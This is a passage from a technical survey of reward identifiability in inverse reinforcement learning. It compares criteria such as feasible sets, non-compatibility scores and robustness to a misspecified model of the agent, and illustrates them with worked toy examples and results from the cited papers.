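| λ | 73% | 510 |
| 2.4λ | 92% | 230 |
| 10λ | 99.995% | 22,000 |

Very strong preferences are also hard to measure, because the agent almost never takes the worse action. The best evidence comes from an agent that takes the worse action about one time in twelve. If the error is absolute, measured in units of λ, weak preferences cause no special difficulty. Confusing (δ, 0, 0) with (0, δ, 0) is then a small mistake when δ is small, whereas it was the largest possible mistake with canonical forms.

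### Two agents with the same reward

An agent's choice depends on both the immediate reward of an action and the value of where it leads. Agents who discount the future differently, or face different transitions, combine these two quantities differently, so an observer watching two such agents may be able to separate the reward from the value.

Cao and colleagues call two environments *value-distinguishing* if the equation

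w(s) − γE[w(s')] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s')] for every state s and action a

holds only when w or w̃ is constant. The marks ˜ refer to the second environment. Each side is an amount that can be added to the reward without changing the behaviour of one of the agents. If the environments are value-distinguishing, the only additions that change neither agent's behaviour are constants, so the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant.

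For example, two people with λ = 1 can each stay where they are or move between the two places. The reward is 0 for staying in place 1, 1 for staying in place 2, and −1 for moving in either direction. One person ignores the future and the other has γ = 0.9.

| | Moves from place 1 | Moves from place 2 |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 27% | 12% |
| γ = 0.9 | 59% | 3% |

The impatient person's log-odds of moving are −1 in place 1 and −2 in place 2, which equal the differences in immediate reward between moving and staying. But these log-odds don't determine how the rewards in the two places compare, because adding 100 to both rewards in place 2 would not change this person's choices.

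The patient person's log-odds of moving from place 1 are 0.35. Taking the future into account raises them by 1.35, so V(2) − V(1) = 1.35/0.9 = 1.5. For staying, the formula for compatible rewards becomes f = log π + 0.1V. The reward for staying in place 2 then exceeds the reward for staying in place 1 by log(0.966/0.413) + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.85 + 0.15 = 1, which is correct.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition into a test a computer can run. The test places the matrices I − γP_a and I − γ̃P̃_a side by side for each action, then stacks the results for all actions. The two policies identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2d − 1. All 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions passed the test.

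If only the discount factors differ, the test is simpler. The differences P_a − P_b between the transition matrices, stacked vertically, must have rank d − 1. The same condition lets an observer recover a state-only reward from one agent.

The estimate can be inaccurate even if the test is passed. If the impatient person had γ = 0.89 instead of 0, they would move from place 1 on 58.1 per cent of occasions, and the patient one on 58.7 per cent. The observer would have to compare the two places using a gap of about half a percentage point. Cao and colleagues suggest checking the ratio of the largest to the second-smallest singular value of the system of equations, which shows how much the system magnifies errors.

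Some rewards cannot be identified no matter how many agents the observer watches. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an *exogenous* variable, one that the agent's actions do not affect, such as the weather. A person may love sunny days, but this does not affect their choices, because nothing they do makes sunshine more likely.

### Predicting behaviour somewhere new

Adding a reward for sunshine also does no harm to predictions, as long as the agent still can't control the weather in the new environment. Rolland and colleagues work out exactly when an incompletely identified reward is enough to predict the policy in a new environment. Let N₁, N₂ and N₃ be the sets of additions to the reward that leave behaviour unchanged in environments 1, 2 and 3. Every reward that fits the agents in environments 1 and 2 gives the right policy in environment 3 exactly when every addition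 in both N₁ and N₂ is also in N₃.

With a single observed agent, the condition is that N₁ lies inside N₃. Both sets have one free value per state, so one can lie inside the other only if they are equal. An arbitrary reward that fits one noisy agent is therefore safe only in environments with the same neutral additions.

Rolland and colleagues tested the condition in a 100-square grid where wind pushes the agent one square in one of four directions. Observing agents under four wind distributions was enough to predict behaviour under any other, but not to identify the full reward. In a model of a firm's investment, observing behaviour at two levels of productivity volatility (0.02 and 0.04) was enough to predict behaviour at a third (0.6). When the observer also knew that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the policies at the first two levels determined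 the reward exactly, with no free constant.

These results assume that the observer knows each policy perfectly. In their 2024 paper on transferability, Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour showed that the rank condition does not guarantee that the learned reward transfers when the observer has only a finite set of demonstrations. They replace this yes-or-no test with the angles between the sets of neutral additions. If the angles between two experts' sets are large enough, the learned reward transfers to any transitions. With one expert, they can guarantee transfer only when the transitions change slightly.

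### One agent with a deadline

As an agent approaches a deadline, it has less future to consider, so observing it is like observing several agents with different degrees of patience. Cao and colleagues study this case when the reward function stays the same at every step and the final payoff is known.

At the last decision, the policy determines the reward up to one unknown value per state. Each sequence of actions from the start gives a linear equation in these values, with each value weighted by how long the agent would spend in that state. The equations determine the reward up to a constant if the agent could be in any state at the last decision and the sequences differ enough for their weights to span all d dimensions, one for each state.

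This can fail on a chessboard. Suppose the agent must move to a neighbouring square at every step, so it alternates between white and black. Adding c to every reward on white squares and subtracting c/γ from every reward on black ones changes the total by the same amount whatever route the agent takes. If the agent can also stay put, its routes no longer have to alternate, and the change in the total can differ between them. In a deterministic environment where the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within m moves, a horizon of m + 1 steps is enough. For the row of four states, starting from state 1, that is four steps.

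Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define two levels of identifiability for noisy agents. A model is *weakly identifiable* if the agent's behaviour determines the total reward of every trajectory from a given starting point, up to a constant. It is *strongly identifiable* if the behaviour determines the reward of every state and action, up to a constant.

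Deterministic environments with one starting state are always weakly identifiable. The probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the observer can calculate the difference between two trajectories' total rewards from how often each occurs. Weak identifiability can fail when transitions are random. For example, if every action leads to every state with equal probability, an agent with one favourite state chooses its actions uniformly, even though trajectories through that state earn it more reward. An agent indifferent between states would behave the same way.

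Kim and colleagues test for strong identifiability using a graph with a node for each state-action pair and an arrow to every pair that can come next. If the model is weakly identifiable and the agent can get from any node to any other, a long enough horizon makes the model strongly identifiable exactly when the graph is aperiodic. A graph is aperiodic when no number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle. The chessboard's graph is not aperiodic, because all its cycles have even length. An equivalent condition is that the graph is *coverable*, meaning that at some time t the agent could be at any node. A horizon of 2t is then enough for strong identifiability.

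The test takes time proportional to the number of arrows. Kim and colleagues suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to know what a mouse values should build a maze that lets the mouse stay where it is.

In *Learning True Objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) extend the analysis to stochastic environments. They write the unknown rewards and the unknown values at each time as one linear system, and check whether its solutions determine the reward up to a constant. In a 5 by 5 grid with a horizon of 15 steps, they found that the reward was strongly identifiable, but not when they removed the agent's option to stay in the same square. In another grid, a wall let the agent move only upwards along the left edge. Starting from the bottom left corner, the rewards along that edge were no longer identifiable.

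Knowing that the reward in that grid depended only on the distances to a burger joint and a charging station was enough to identify it from the policy, for every placement of the two that Shehab and colleagues tried. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) uses prior knowledge for the harder problem of rewards that change over time. It assumes either that the changes are rare or that a few features account for the reward.

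### How economists fix the free values

Economists derived the same model from different assumptions. In his 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who decided when to replace the engines of a fleet of buses, John Rust assumed that Zurcher's decisions were optimal but depended partly on factors Rust couldn't observe. In such *dynamic discrete choice* models, each option's payoff includes a shock that changes every period and that only the decision-maker sees. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the choice probabilities are again a softmax.

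Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models match exactly when the shocks have mean zero and unit scale and λ = 1, so records of states and actions cannot show whether a person likes variety or has hidden reasons for their choices. The proof also shows that, in economic terms, setting λ = 1 means measuring rewards in units of the typical shock. The size of that shock in money or any other unit has to come from another source.

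Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that the choice probabilities leave one free value per state, and they removed this freedom with an *anchor action*. In every state, the economist must know the reward of one action, which we can take to be 0. For the anchor action a₀, the formula for compatible rewards becomes

V(s) = −λ log π(a₀|s) + γE[V(s')].

V(s) is then the expected discounted sum of −λ log π(a₀|s) along the path of an agent that always takes the anchor action. The observer can compute this from the policy and the transitions, then use it to calculate the rewards of all the other actions.

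Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, because every observable policy is still possible. But a false anchor can make predictions badly wrong. Suppose an economist sees only the patient person in the two places and assumes that staying has reward 0 in both. The method then returns 8 for moving from place 1 to place 2 and −11 for moving back. These rewards reproduce the patient person's choices exactly, but they predict that the impatient person will move from place 1 more than 99.9 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 27 per cent. In Rust's study, the anchor is the action of replacing the engine, and the economist can look up what that costs.

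Computer scientists more often restrict the form of the reward. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a classifier to tell an expert's behaviour from a program's, and is designed to split the classifier's score into a reward and a shaping term. Kang shows that a perfectly trained classifier reveals only log π(a|s), which the observer could have estimated directly. Recovering the reward from log π(a|s) requires deterministic transitions, sufficiently connected states and a reward that depends only on the state.

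### What the statistical results estimate

Recent statistical papers study how quickly estimates improve with more data, which requires first choosing which reward to estimate. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) choose the compatible reward with the smallest mean square, weighting each state and action by how often the expert visits it in the long run. This reward always exists and is unique, but it need not be the true reward.

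For the patient person, the target happens to be close to the true reward. In the target, staying in place 2 is worth 0.99 more than staying in place 1 (the true difference is 1), and moving is worse than staying by 0.88 in place 1 and 2.12 in place 2 (the true differences are 1 and 2). It would predict that the impatient person leaves place 1 29 per cent of the time instead of 27. The target is accurate here because the true rewards are small. A person whose true rewards were 8 and −11 for moving and 0 for staying would behave in the same way, so the target would be the same but badly wrong.

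Belomestny and colleagues estimate the target by fitting a policy to the data, multiplying its logarithm by λ and removing the shaping part by orthogonal projection, which can't enlarge the error. With D policy parameters and N observations, the squared error is of order λ²D/N, apart from logarithmic factors and the time the trajectory takes to become nearly independent of its starting point. An observer therefore needs four times as much data for the same error if λ doubles.

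Convergence is slower when the policy can be any smooth function of a continuous state. With m dimensions and smoothness k (roughly, the number of derivatives), the squared error falls like (λ²/N) to the power 2k/(2k + m). For k = 2 and m = 4, it falls only like the square root of λ²/N. Belomestny and colleagues prove a matching lower limit on the error for a closely related family of rewards with a fixed v, so the slow rate is not just a weakness of their method.

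*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) considers agents with a deadline whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. It assumes that any change in the weights changes behaviour. The squared error of the estimated weights then falls like 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories. Earlier bounds on the mismatch between the learned policy and the expert's fell only like 1/√n.

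They measure the error in a norm that gives more importance to weights with more influence on behaviour. In a deterministic environment, if the expert follows the model, the squared error in this norm is of order λq/n. They prove that no method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. The corresponding squared error in a trajectory's total reward is about λ²q/n for large n, which depends on λ in the same way as the result of Belomestny and colleagues. With five features, λ = 1 and 500 trajectories, the typical error in a trajectory's total reward is about 0.1, up to a constant factor.

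Unlike Amin and Singh's norm, both of these give little weight to actions that the expert rarely takes. The error therefore stays small even for very strong preferences, although estimating such a preference to within 10 per cent could take 22,000 choices. The patient person spends only about one day in twenty in place 1, so an error about that place hardly counts. It would count in full for someone who wanted to predict how a person confined there would behave.

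## Can success be defined without recovering one reward?

Exact and approximate identification both compare the output with the agent's own reward. Other researchers define success without that comparison, requiring that the output explain the observed policy, lead to a policy as good as the agent's, or include every reward that fits. We can test these criteria on Ada, who always moves right along the row of four states and whose reward is (1, 2, 3, 4). We will use two wrong answers, (0, 0, 0, 1) and a constant reward, and a discount factor of 0.9 throughout.

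### A reward that explains the policy

The simplest criterion is that the observed policy must be optimal under the learned reward, but a constant reward meets it because it makes every policy optimal. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) excludes constant rewards by requiring the agent's action to be strictly better than every alternative.

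Ng and Russell's condition requires that the loss from each single departure from the agent's policy not be negative. For a positive β, a problem is *β-strictly separable* if some reward whose absolute entries sum to 1 makes every such loss at least β. Komanduru and Honorio assume that no alternative has the same effect as the agent's action, so we leave out state 4, where staying and moving right have the same effect. In the other three states, the reward (−0.083, 0, 0, 0.917) makes every loss at least 0.826, and no other reward of that size gives a higher minimum loss.

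Their algorithm considers rewards that make every loss at least 1 and looks for the one with the smallest sum of absolute entries. This excludes a constant reward, because all its losses are zero. In the row, the algorithm returns about (−0.1, 0, 0, 1.11). This reward reproduces Ada's policy, but its canonical form is about (0, 0.08, 0.08, 1), which is wrong by 0.58 in state 3. An agent with this reward would take the even gamble between states 1 and 4 if offered it, while Ada stays.

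Separability is a property of the environment and the policy, so it does not show that the agent has any preferences. If Ben is indifferent but copies Ada, the algorithm returns the same reward for him as for her. Some agents with preferences also fail the condition. Suppose an agent paces between two equally good states, although it could stay in either. Every reward that fits makes pacing and staying equally good, so none makes the losses positive.

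The size of β determines how much data the observer needs. Komanduru and Honorio's observer knows the policy but must estimate the transition probabilities. Each loss is a weighted sum of rewards, with weights that depend on these probabilities. If the estimated weights are off by at most ε, the loss is off by at most ε times the sum of the absolute rewards. In the algorithm's output, that sum is at most 1/(β − ε), because dividing the reward that defines β by β − ε gives a reward that meets all the estimated constraints. The true losses are therefore at least 1 − ε/(β − ε), which is nonnegative as long as ε is at most β/2.

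With d states, k actions and a fixed discount factor, their method needs on the order of d² log(dk)/β² samples. In tests on thirty random problems with five states, five actions and β of about 0.0032, their rewards made the policy truly optimal in almost every trial once the sample size reached that order. Ng and Russell's linear program did much worse on the same data, probably because it allows losses of exactly zero, so a small error in the estimated probabilities can make its answer violate a constraint.

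In *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2021) also prove that every algorithm needs a minimum number of samples. They construct a family of two-action problems in which one action's transitions are always the same and the other's differ slightly, so that each problem needs a different reward. With fewer than about log(d)/(d²β²) samples, any algorithm picks the wrong problem at least half the time when d is large. For the family with the largest β, this minimum is of order d log d.

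The necessary and sufficient numbers of samples depend on β in the same way but differ by a factor of about d⁴. For seven states, seven actions and β of about 0.0032, the minimum is about 370 samples, while the sufficient number is on the order of 19 million. All five methods that Komanduru and Honorio tested on such problems succeeded less than half the time when the number of samples was near the minimum.

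In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021) extend the same criterion to states that can take any value in an interval. They approximate the transitions by a finite sum of smooth functions and impose the constraints on a grid of states, with a margin large enough to cover the states between grid points. Success still means that the learned reward makes the observed policy optimal, so it guarantees nothing about how the agent would choose when offered a gamble it has never faced.

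### A policy as good as the agent's

In *apprenticeship learning*, which Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng introduced in 2004, the learner has to return a policy rather than a reward. Komanduru and Honorio describe the goal as a policy whose value is close to the expert's under an unspecified true reward.

This is possible without knowing the reward because, for any given reward, a policy's value depends only on how often it visits each state. Starting in state 1, Ada arrives in states 1 to 4 with total discounted frequencies of 0, 1, 0.9 and 8.1. Multiplying these by her rewards and adding the results gives a value of 37.1. If a learner's frequencies differ from hers by at most ε in every state, its value differs from hers by at most ε times the sum of the absolute rewards, whatever those rewards are. Abbeel and Ng replace individual states with known features, such as a car's speed or lane, and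 assume the reward is a weighted sum of them. Their algorithm tries different weights to find a policy that matches the expert's frequencies, and the weights it ends with need not be the expert's.

A constant reward can therefore pass or fail, depending on the policy returned with it. A learner that returns it with "always move right" matches Ada exactly, but one that returns it with "always stay" earns only 10 from state 1 and falls 27.1 short. When the true reward is constant, every policy earns the same, so the criterion needs no exception for Ben.

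The guarantee also doesn't require the expert to be optimal, because a learner that matches the expert's frequencies does about as well as the expert either way. Komanduru and Honorio object that similar value is not enough for someone who wants to replicate the expert's policy, since policies that behave differently can earn nearly the same value.

The guarantee covers only the environment and starting states that the learner has seen. If Ada had always started in state 3, her frequencies would be 0, 0, 0 and 10, and would give no information about what to do in state 1. Her frequencies in the row also don't determine whether to take the gamble in state 3, and a learner that kept the weights (0, 0, 0, 1) would wrongly take it. To extend the guarantee to a new environment, the learner needs demonstrations there or a reward that is also correct there.

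### Returning the whole feasible set

An algorithm can also avoid the choice by returning every reward that fits. Metelli and colleagues judge such an output by its distance from the true feasible set. Their measure is the *Hausdorff distance*. For every reward in either set, find the distance to the nearest reward in the other set, and take the largest of these distances:

H(K, K̂) = max { sup over R in K of inf over R̂ in K̂ of d(R, R̂), sup over R̂ in K̂ of inf over R in K of d(R, R̂) }.

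Here K is the true set, K̂ is the output, and d is the largest difference between two rewards in any entry.

Suppose we know that R(1) = 0, R(4) = 1 and R(3) lies between them. The agent stays in state 3 when it could take an even gamble between states 1 and 4, so R(3) can be anything from 0.5 to 1. An observer who estimates the chance of reaching state 4 at 0.6 returns the interval from 0.6 to 1, which is 0.1 away from the correct interval. An observer who returns only the value 1 is 0.5 away, because 0.5 also fits and is that far from 1. Returning the full range from 0 to 1 is also 0.5 away, so an output can fail by including too much as well as too little.

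Metelli and colleagues call an algorithm *probably approximately correct* if, with probability at least 1 − δ, this distance is at most ε. Their agent has H steps before a deadline, and rewards between −1 and 1 may depend on the state, the action and the step. When the transition probabilities are the same at every step, any such algorithm needs, for some problem, an average of at least

(1/512) · (H²dk/ε²) · (½ log(1/δ) + d/5)

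samples. The proof assumes at least nine states, two actions and twelve steps, and a δ of at most 1/32. For 100 states, four actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the minimum is about 700,000. Metelli and colleagues' own algorithm, which samples every state, action and step equally often, matches the formula up to constants and logarithmic factors. Those are large, however, and the number that their theorem guarantees to be enough is about 155 billion in this example.

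The formula contains the square of the number of states because the set includes rewards that depend on any combination of next states, so the observer has to estimate the whole distribution of next states accurately. Amin and Singh's experimenter does not have to estimate this distribution because they know the transitions exactly.

Constant rewards need no exception under this criterion. The feasible set depends only on the environment and the policy, so it is the same for Ada and for Ben when he copies her. An algorithm that returns this set is correct for both of them, because it does not have to pick out the agent's own reward. Returning a single constant reward still fails. The feasible set contains both the zero reward and (1, 1, 1, 1), so an output containing only the zero reward is at least 1 away from that set.

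The guarantee is less secure for rewards that depend only on the state, which are the ones Amin and Singh study. In an example adapted from Metelli and colleagues, the agent prefers a gamble that reaches state 4 with probability 0.51 and state 1 otherwise to an even gamble between the same states, so R(4) ≥ R(1). If the observer estimates the probability at 0.49, every reward in the estimated set has R(1) ≥ R(4) instead. A reward of −1 in state 1 and 1 in state 4 belongs to the true set, but the nearest reward in the estimated set gives both states 0. The distance between the sets is therefore at least 1, however close the two probabilities are to 0.5. When rewards may also depend on the action, a bonus of 0.02 for the chosen gamble offsets the error, and the two sets stay close.

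Requiring a margin, as Komanduru and Honorio do, does not remove this problem. Metelli and colleagues give an example where a small error in the transition probabilities means that no reward has the required margin.

### When the data cannot grow

An observer who has only old records can't try the actions that nobody took. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati and colleagues prove that the feasible set is then impossible to learn in general, even from unlimited records of the same kind. They replace it with two sets that the observer can learn. The *sub-feasible set* contains the rewards that explain the behaviour whatever the missing transitions are. The *super-feasible set* contains the rewards that explain it for at least one possible version of the missing transitions. The true feasible set lies between these two sets, and they prove that no learnable sets bound it more tightly.

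Suppose the records of the row contain only Ada's own journeys from state 1, so the observer doesn't know what the other action does. It could lead straight to any state. Ada's route is best in every case only if no state is better to reach than the next one along the route, which requires R(2) = R(3) = R(4) ≥ R(1). The reward (0, 1, 1, 1) belongs to the sub-feasible set, but Ada's own reward does not. The other action might instead do the same thing as moving right, in which case any behaviour is optimal. The super-feasible set therefore contains every reward, even (4, 3, 2, 1). If the records also show someone staying in each state, the sub-feasible set grows and the super-feasible set shrinks until both equal the true feasible set.

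A user can trust that a reward in the sub-feasible set explains the behaviour, and can reject any reward outside the super-feasible set. Estimation errors could make both conclusions wrong, so Lazzati and colleagues give a cautious algorithm that also allows for errors in estimating the observed transitions. With high probability, its inner set contains only rewards that explain the behaviour, and its outer set contains every such reward. This caution requires more data. Constant rewards belong to both sets regardless of the data.

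### Scoring rewards by compatibility

The feasible set can also be hard to learn when there are many states. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) prove in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that learning it can require at least as many observations of the expert as there are states, even when a few known features determine all rewards and transitions.

The full proof is in *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025). An agent makes one decision, in one of d states. In every state, the reward is θ for the first action and 0 for the second. If the agent would take the first action in every state, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If it would take the second action in even one state, θ has to be 0, which makes the reward constant. An observer who has seen the agent take only the first action, and not in every state, can't tell whether the reward has to be constant.

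Lazzati and colleagues respond by scoring each candidate reward. The score, called *non-compatibility*, is the value of the best policy under that reward minus the value of the agent's policy under it. A reward in the feasible set scores 0, and one under which the agent's policy is nearly optimal scores slightly more. The table gives scores for Ada's policy from state 1, using discounting instead of Lazzati and colleagues' deadline.

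| Candidate reward | Best value | Value of always moving right | Non-compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3, 4) | 37.1 | 37.1 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| (1, 2, 4.1, 4) | 38.9 | 38.1 | 0.8 |
| (4, 3, 2, 1) | 40 | 12.9 | 27.1 |
| (0.004, 0.003, 0.002, 0.001) | 0.04 | 0.013 | 0.027 |

The feasible set excludes both (1, 2, 4.1, 4) and (4, 3, 2, 1), while the score shows that the first comes much closer to explaining the behaviour. However, shrinking a reward also shrinks its score, so a reward that reverses all of Ada's preferences can look better than one that is nearly right, as the last row shows. A threshold on the score is therefore meaningful only for candidates of similar size, and a constant reward always passes.

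A low score is also weak evidence that a reward is right about options the agent didn't choose. In an example from Lazzati and colleagues, a woman values a muffin at 1, a cake at 0.99 and vegetable soup at −1, so she eats the muffin. One candidate reward puts the cake just above the muffin and keeps the soup at −1. Another puts the soup just above the muffin and the cake at −1. Both score 0.01, although the second is badly wrong about the cake and the soup.

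In practice, this lets the observer test one reward at a time. Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm, CATY-IRL, estimates the agent's value from demonstrations and the best possible value by exploring the environment. With high probability, its estimated scores are within ε of the true ones for all candidates at once. If it then accepts every reward with an estimated score of at most ε, it includes every reward that fits and none with a true score above 2ε. When a few known features determine the rewards and transitions, the amount of data it needs depends on the number of features, not the number of states.

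*Reward Compatibility* extends the method to fixed records and to imperfect experts. For example, an observer may know that the expert falls short of the best possible value by an amount between L and U. A candidate reward then fits if its non-compatibility lies in that range. If L is above zero, constant rewards don't fit, because an agent with a constant reward is indifferent between all policies and can't fall short.

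### When one reward must still be chosen

A feasible set is useful for prediction wherever all its rewards imply the same choice. Every reward that fits Ada's behaviour makes state 4 at least as good as state 3, so she should accept state 4 in exchange for state 3 in any environment where she must settle in one of them. The rewards imply different predictions about the gamble in state 3, so another experiment is necessary, which a user can see from the whole set but not from (0, 0, 0, 1) alone.

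If no further experiment is possible, the user might choose the action whose worst-case loss over the whole set is smallest. With rewards between 0 and 1, staying in state 3 can lose up to 0.95 per step, because (0.9, 0.9, 0, 1) also fits Ada's behaviour. Gambling loses at most 0.5, when state 3 is as good as state 4 and state 1 is worth 0. Under this cautious rule, the user would therefore gamble, which is the wrong choice for Ada. Constant rewards do not affect the calculation, because no action loses anything under them.

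Software often needs a single reward. Metelli and colleagues leave open how the accuracy of an estimated feasible set relates to the accuracy of one reward selected from it. Kim and colleagues select the feasible reward under which the demonstrators beat a poor baseline policy by the most. A constant reward gives the demonstrators and the baseline the same value, so this rule never selects it if another feasible reward favours the demonstrators. In the row, with a baseline that stays or moves right at random, the rule returns (0, 0, 0, 1), which is wrong about Ada by 2/3 in state 3.

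The table compares the criteria when the true reward is (1, 2, 3, 4) and the observer has seen only the row.

| Criterion | Constant output | Output (0, 0, 0, 1) | What a user can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy is optimal | passes | passes | the agent's policy is among the best under the reward |
| Policy is strictly optimal | fails | passes | optimising the reward reproduces the policy in the row |
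| Policy as good as the agent's | depends on the policy returned | passes | good behaviour in the row from the same starting states |
| Feasible set within a small ε | fails | fails | predictions on which the whole set agrees |
| Low non-compatibility | passes | passes | grounds to reject rewards of similar size with high scores |
| ε-identification with ε = 0.1 | fails | fails | small losses in any environment, relative to the reward's range |

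Only ε-identification lets a user use one reward in any new environment with bounded loss, but it requires experiments that reveal how the agent ranks every state.

### A test with a language model

Kim and colleagues apply the feasible-set approach to demonstrators who are all imperfect. The user states a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal behaviour, and a reward is feasible if every demonstrator stays within their limit under that reward. They measure success by the largest shortfall a truly optimal policy could have under any feasible reward. They prove that this shortfall is small if the demonstrators, taken together, come close to optimal behaviour. It can also be small when no demonstrator is nearly optimal, provided that the limits rule out every badly wrong reward.

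This measure is one-sided, so a set containing only a constant reward would have a gap of zero. The score in Kim and colleagues' maze experiment is also one-sided. It measures how far the best policy falls short under the selected reward. With 20 demonstrators who each knew one shortcut, their method scored 0.043 and a maximum-entropy method, which assumes noisy choices, scored 0.550. A constant reward would have scored a perfect 0, although their selection rule prevents their method from choosing one.

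Their experiment with a language model uses a different criterion. The tasks are arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to tools that add, subtract, multiply, divide and take powers. Each of five artificial demonstrators uses one tool correctly and makes dummy calls for the rest. Kim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score responses from these demonstrations. They measured success by how often the model ranked the correct response above one with at most one wrong call.

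A constant reward wins half of these comparisons, so it is a meaningful baseline here. The maximum-entropy method won only 32 per cent on average, which Kim and colleagues attribute to fitting the pooled data, in which most tool calls are wrong. Their own method won 64 per cent with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. They compared responses directly because training a second model on the learned scores could have obscured the result. The experiment therefore measures whether the scores rank responses correctly, not how well a model trained to maximise them would use the tools.

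## Do the criteria hold if the assumed model of the agent is wrong?

Every criterion so far relies on a known rule connecting the agent's reward to its behaviour. Amin and Singh's agent always takes a best action, the noisy agent follows the softmax, and Kim and colleagues' demonstrators fall short of the best by no more than a stated amount. People follow none of these rules exactly. They misjudge probabilities, put off unpleasant tasks and let irrelevant numbers influence what they will pay. An algorithm that meets its criterion under the assumed rule may therefore return a reward that the person doesn't have.

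### When the rule is unknown too

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use *planner* to mean the rule p that turns a reward function R into a policy, so the planner includes all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who already knows the policy π has to find a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

Suppose an agent can settle in state 1 or state 4 and chooses state 4. It may be maximising the reward R = (1, 2, 3, 4) or minimising −R = (−1, −2, −3, −4), where state 4 has the lowest entry.

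| Agent's rule | Agent's reward | Agent's choice | Choice of a robot that maximises this reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| maximise | (1, 2, 3, 4) | state 4 | state 4 |
| maximise | (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) | state 4 | state 4 |
| minimise | (−1, −2, −3, −4) | state 4 | state 1 |
| go to state 4 regardless | any | state 4 | depends on the reward |

The first two rows differ only in units, which is harmless because the robot does the same thing in both. If the observer wrongly chooses the third row, the robot takes the agent to its worst state, and the agent loses 3 points at every step. On Amin and Singh's scale the error is 1, the maximum.

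The same construction works for any planner p. Let −p be the planner that treats each reward as p would treat its negative, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so the pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) produce the same policy in every environment, and no series of experiments can distinguish them. If the planner can ignore the reward, as in the last row of the table, then every reward is compatible with every policy.

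Acting cautiously gives little protection. For any policy, the loss under R plus the loss under −R equals the gap between the best and worst policies' returns under R, because the policy's own return cancels. At least one of the two losses is then at least half that gap. A robot that tosses a coin between states 1 and 4 loses exactly half the gap under either reward, and no policy has a smaller worst-case loss.

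### Why simplicity does not settle it

An observer might dismiss the minimiser as a needlessly complicated explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea by measuring the complexity of a pair as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. For Ada, who always moves right, three odd pairs turn out to be very simple:

- a planner that returns "move right" whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere;
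- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for moving right and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

Given a program for any planner-reward pair that fits, we can generate Ada's policy by running the planner on the reward. A few more lines of code turn that policy into any of these three pairs, so no pair that fits can have a much shorter program than these three. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so the true pair and its opposite are about equally simple.

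How much "a few more lines" adds depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair has a one-character name, but only if they already knew which pair was true.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would endorse is more complex than the odd ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The result about the opposite reward doesn't depend on this conjecture. It also holds under a fix others have suggested, which requires the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. That requirement excludes the three odd pairs but not the pair with the opposite reward, because reversing signs hardly changes the length of either part.

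They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that behaviour alone cannot supply them. Even the weak assumption that the agent does better by its own reward than it would by acting at random rules out −R, because a policy that beats random behaviour under R does worse than random under −R. But it still allows the reward of 1 for moving right, which gives no guidance about gambles.

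### Success under a wrong rule

An observer can also fix a rule in advance and ask how wrong it may be. Skalse and Abate write f for the rule the algorithm assumes and g for the rule the agent follows. The algorithm receives the policy g(R), where R is the agent's true reward, and returns a reward R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R). The user chooses which rewards count as equivalent, such as those that have the same optimal policies in the environment or those that rank all policies in the same order. The rule f is *robust to misspecification with g* if four conditions hold.

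1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent. Whatever the algorithm returns is then equivalent to the true reward.
2. Every policy that g can produce, f can produce too. Otherwise the algorithm might meet behaviour that its model treats as impossible, and nothing would determine its output.
3. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent, so the algorithm would succeed if its model were right. Given the first condition, this matters only for policies that the real agent never produces.
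4. The rules f and g differ, since otherwise the model is not wrong.

Suppose the commuter values the train, the bus and walking at 2, 1 and 0 and chooses by a softmax with λ = 2, while the observer assumes λ = 1. The observer recovers (1, 0.5, 0), which ranks all three options correctly, so the assumed rule passes.

Skalse and Abate prove that if f meets the third condition, it is robust to a different rule g exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)), where t replaces each reward with an equivalent one. That is, the real agent must behave as the model would for some reward equivalent to its own.

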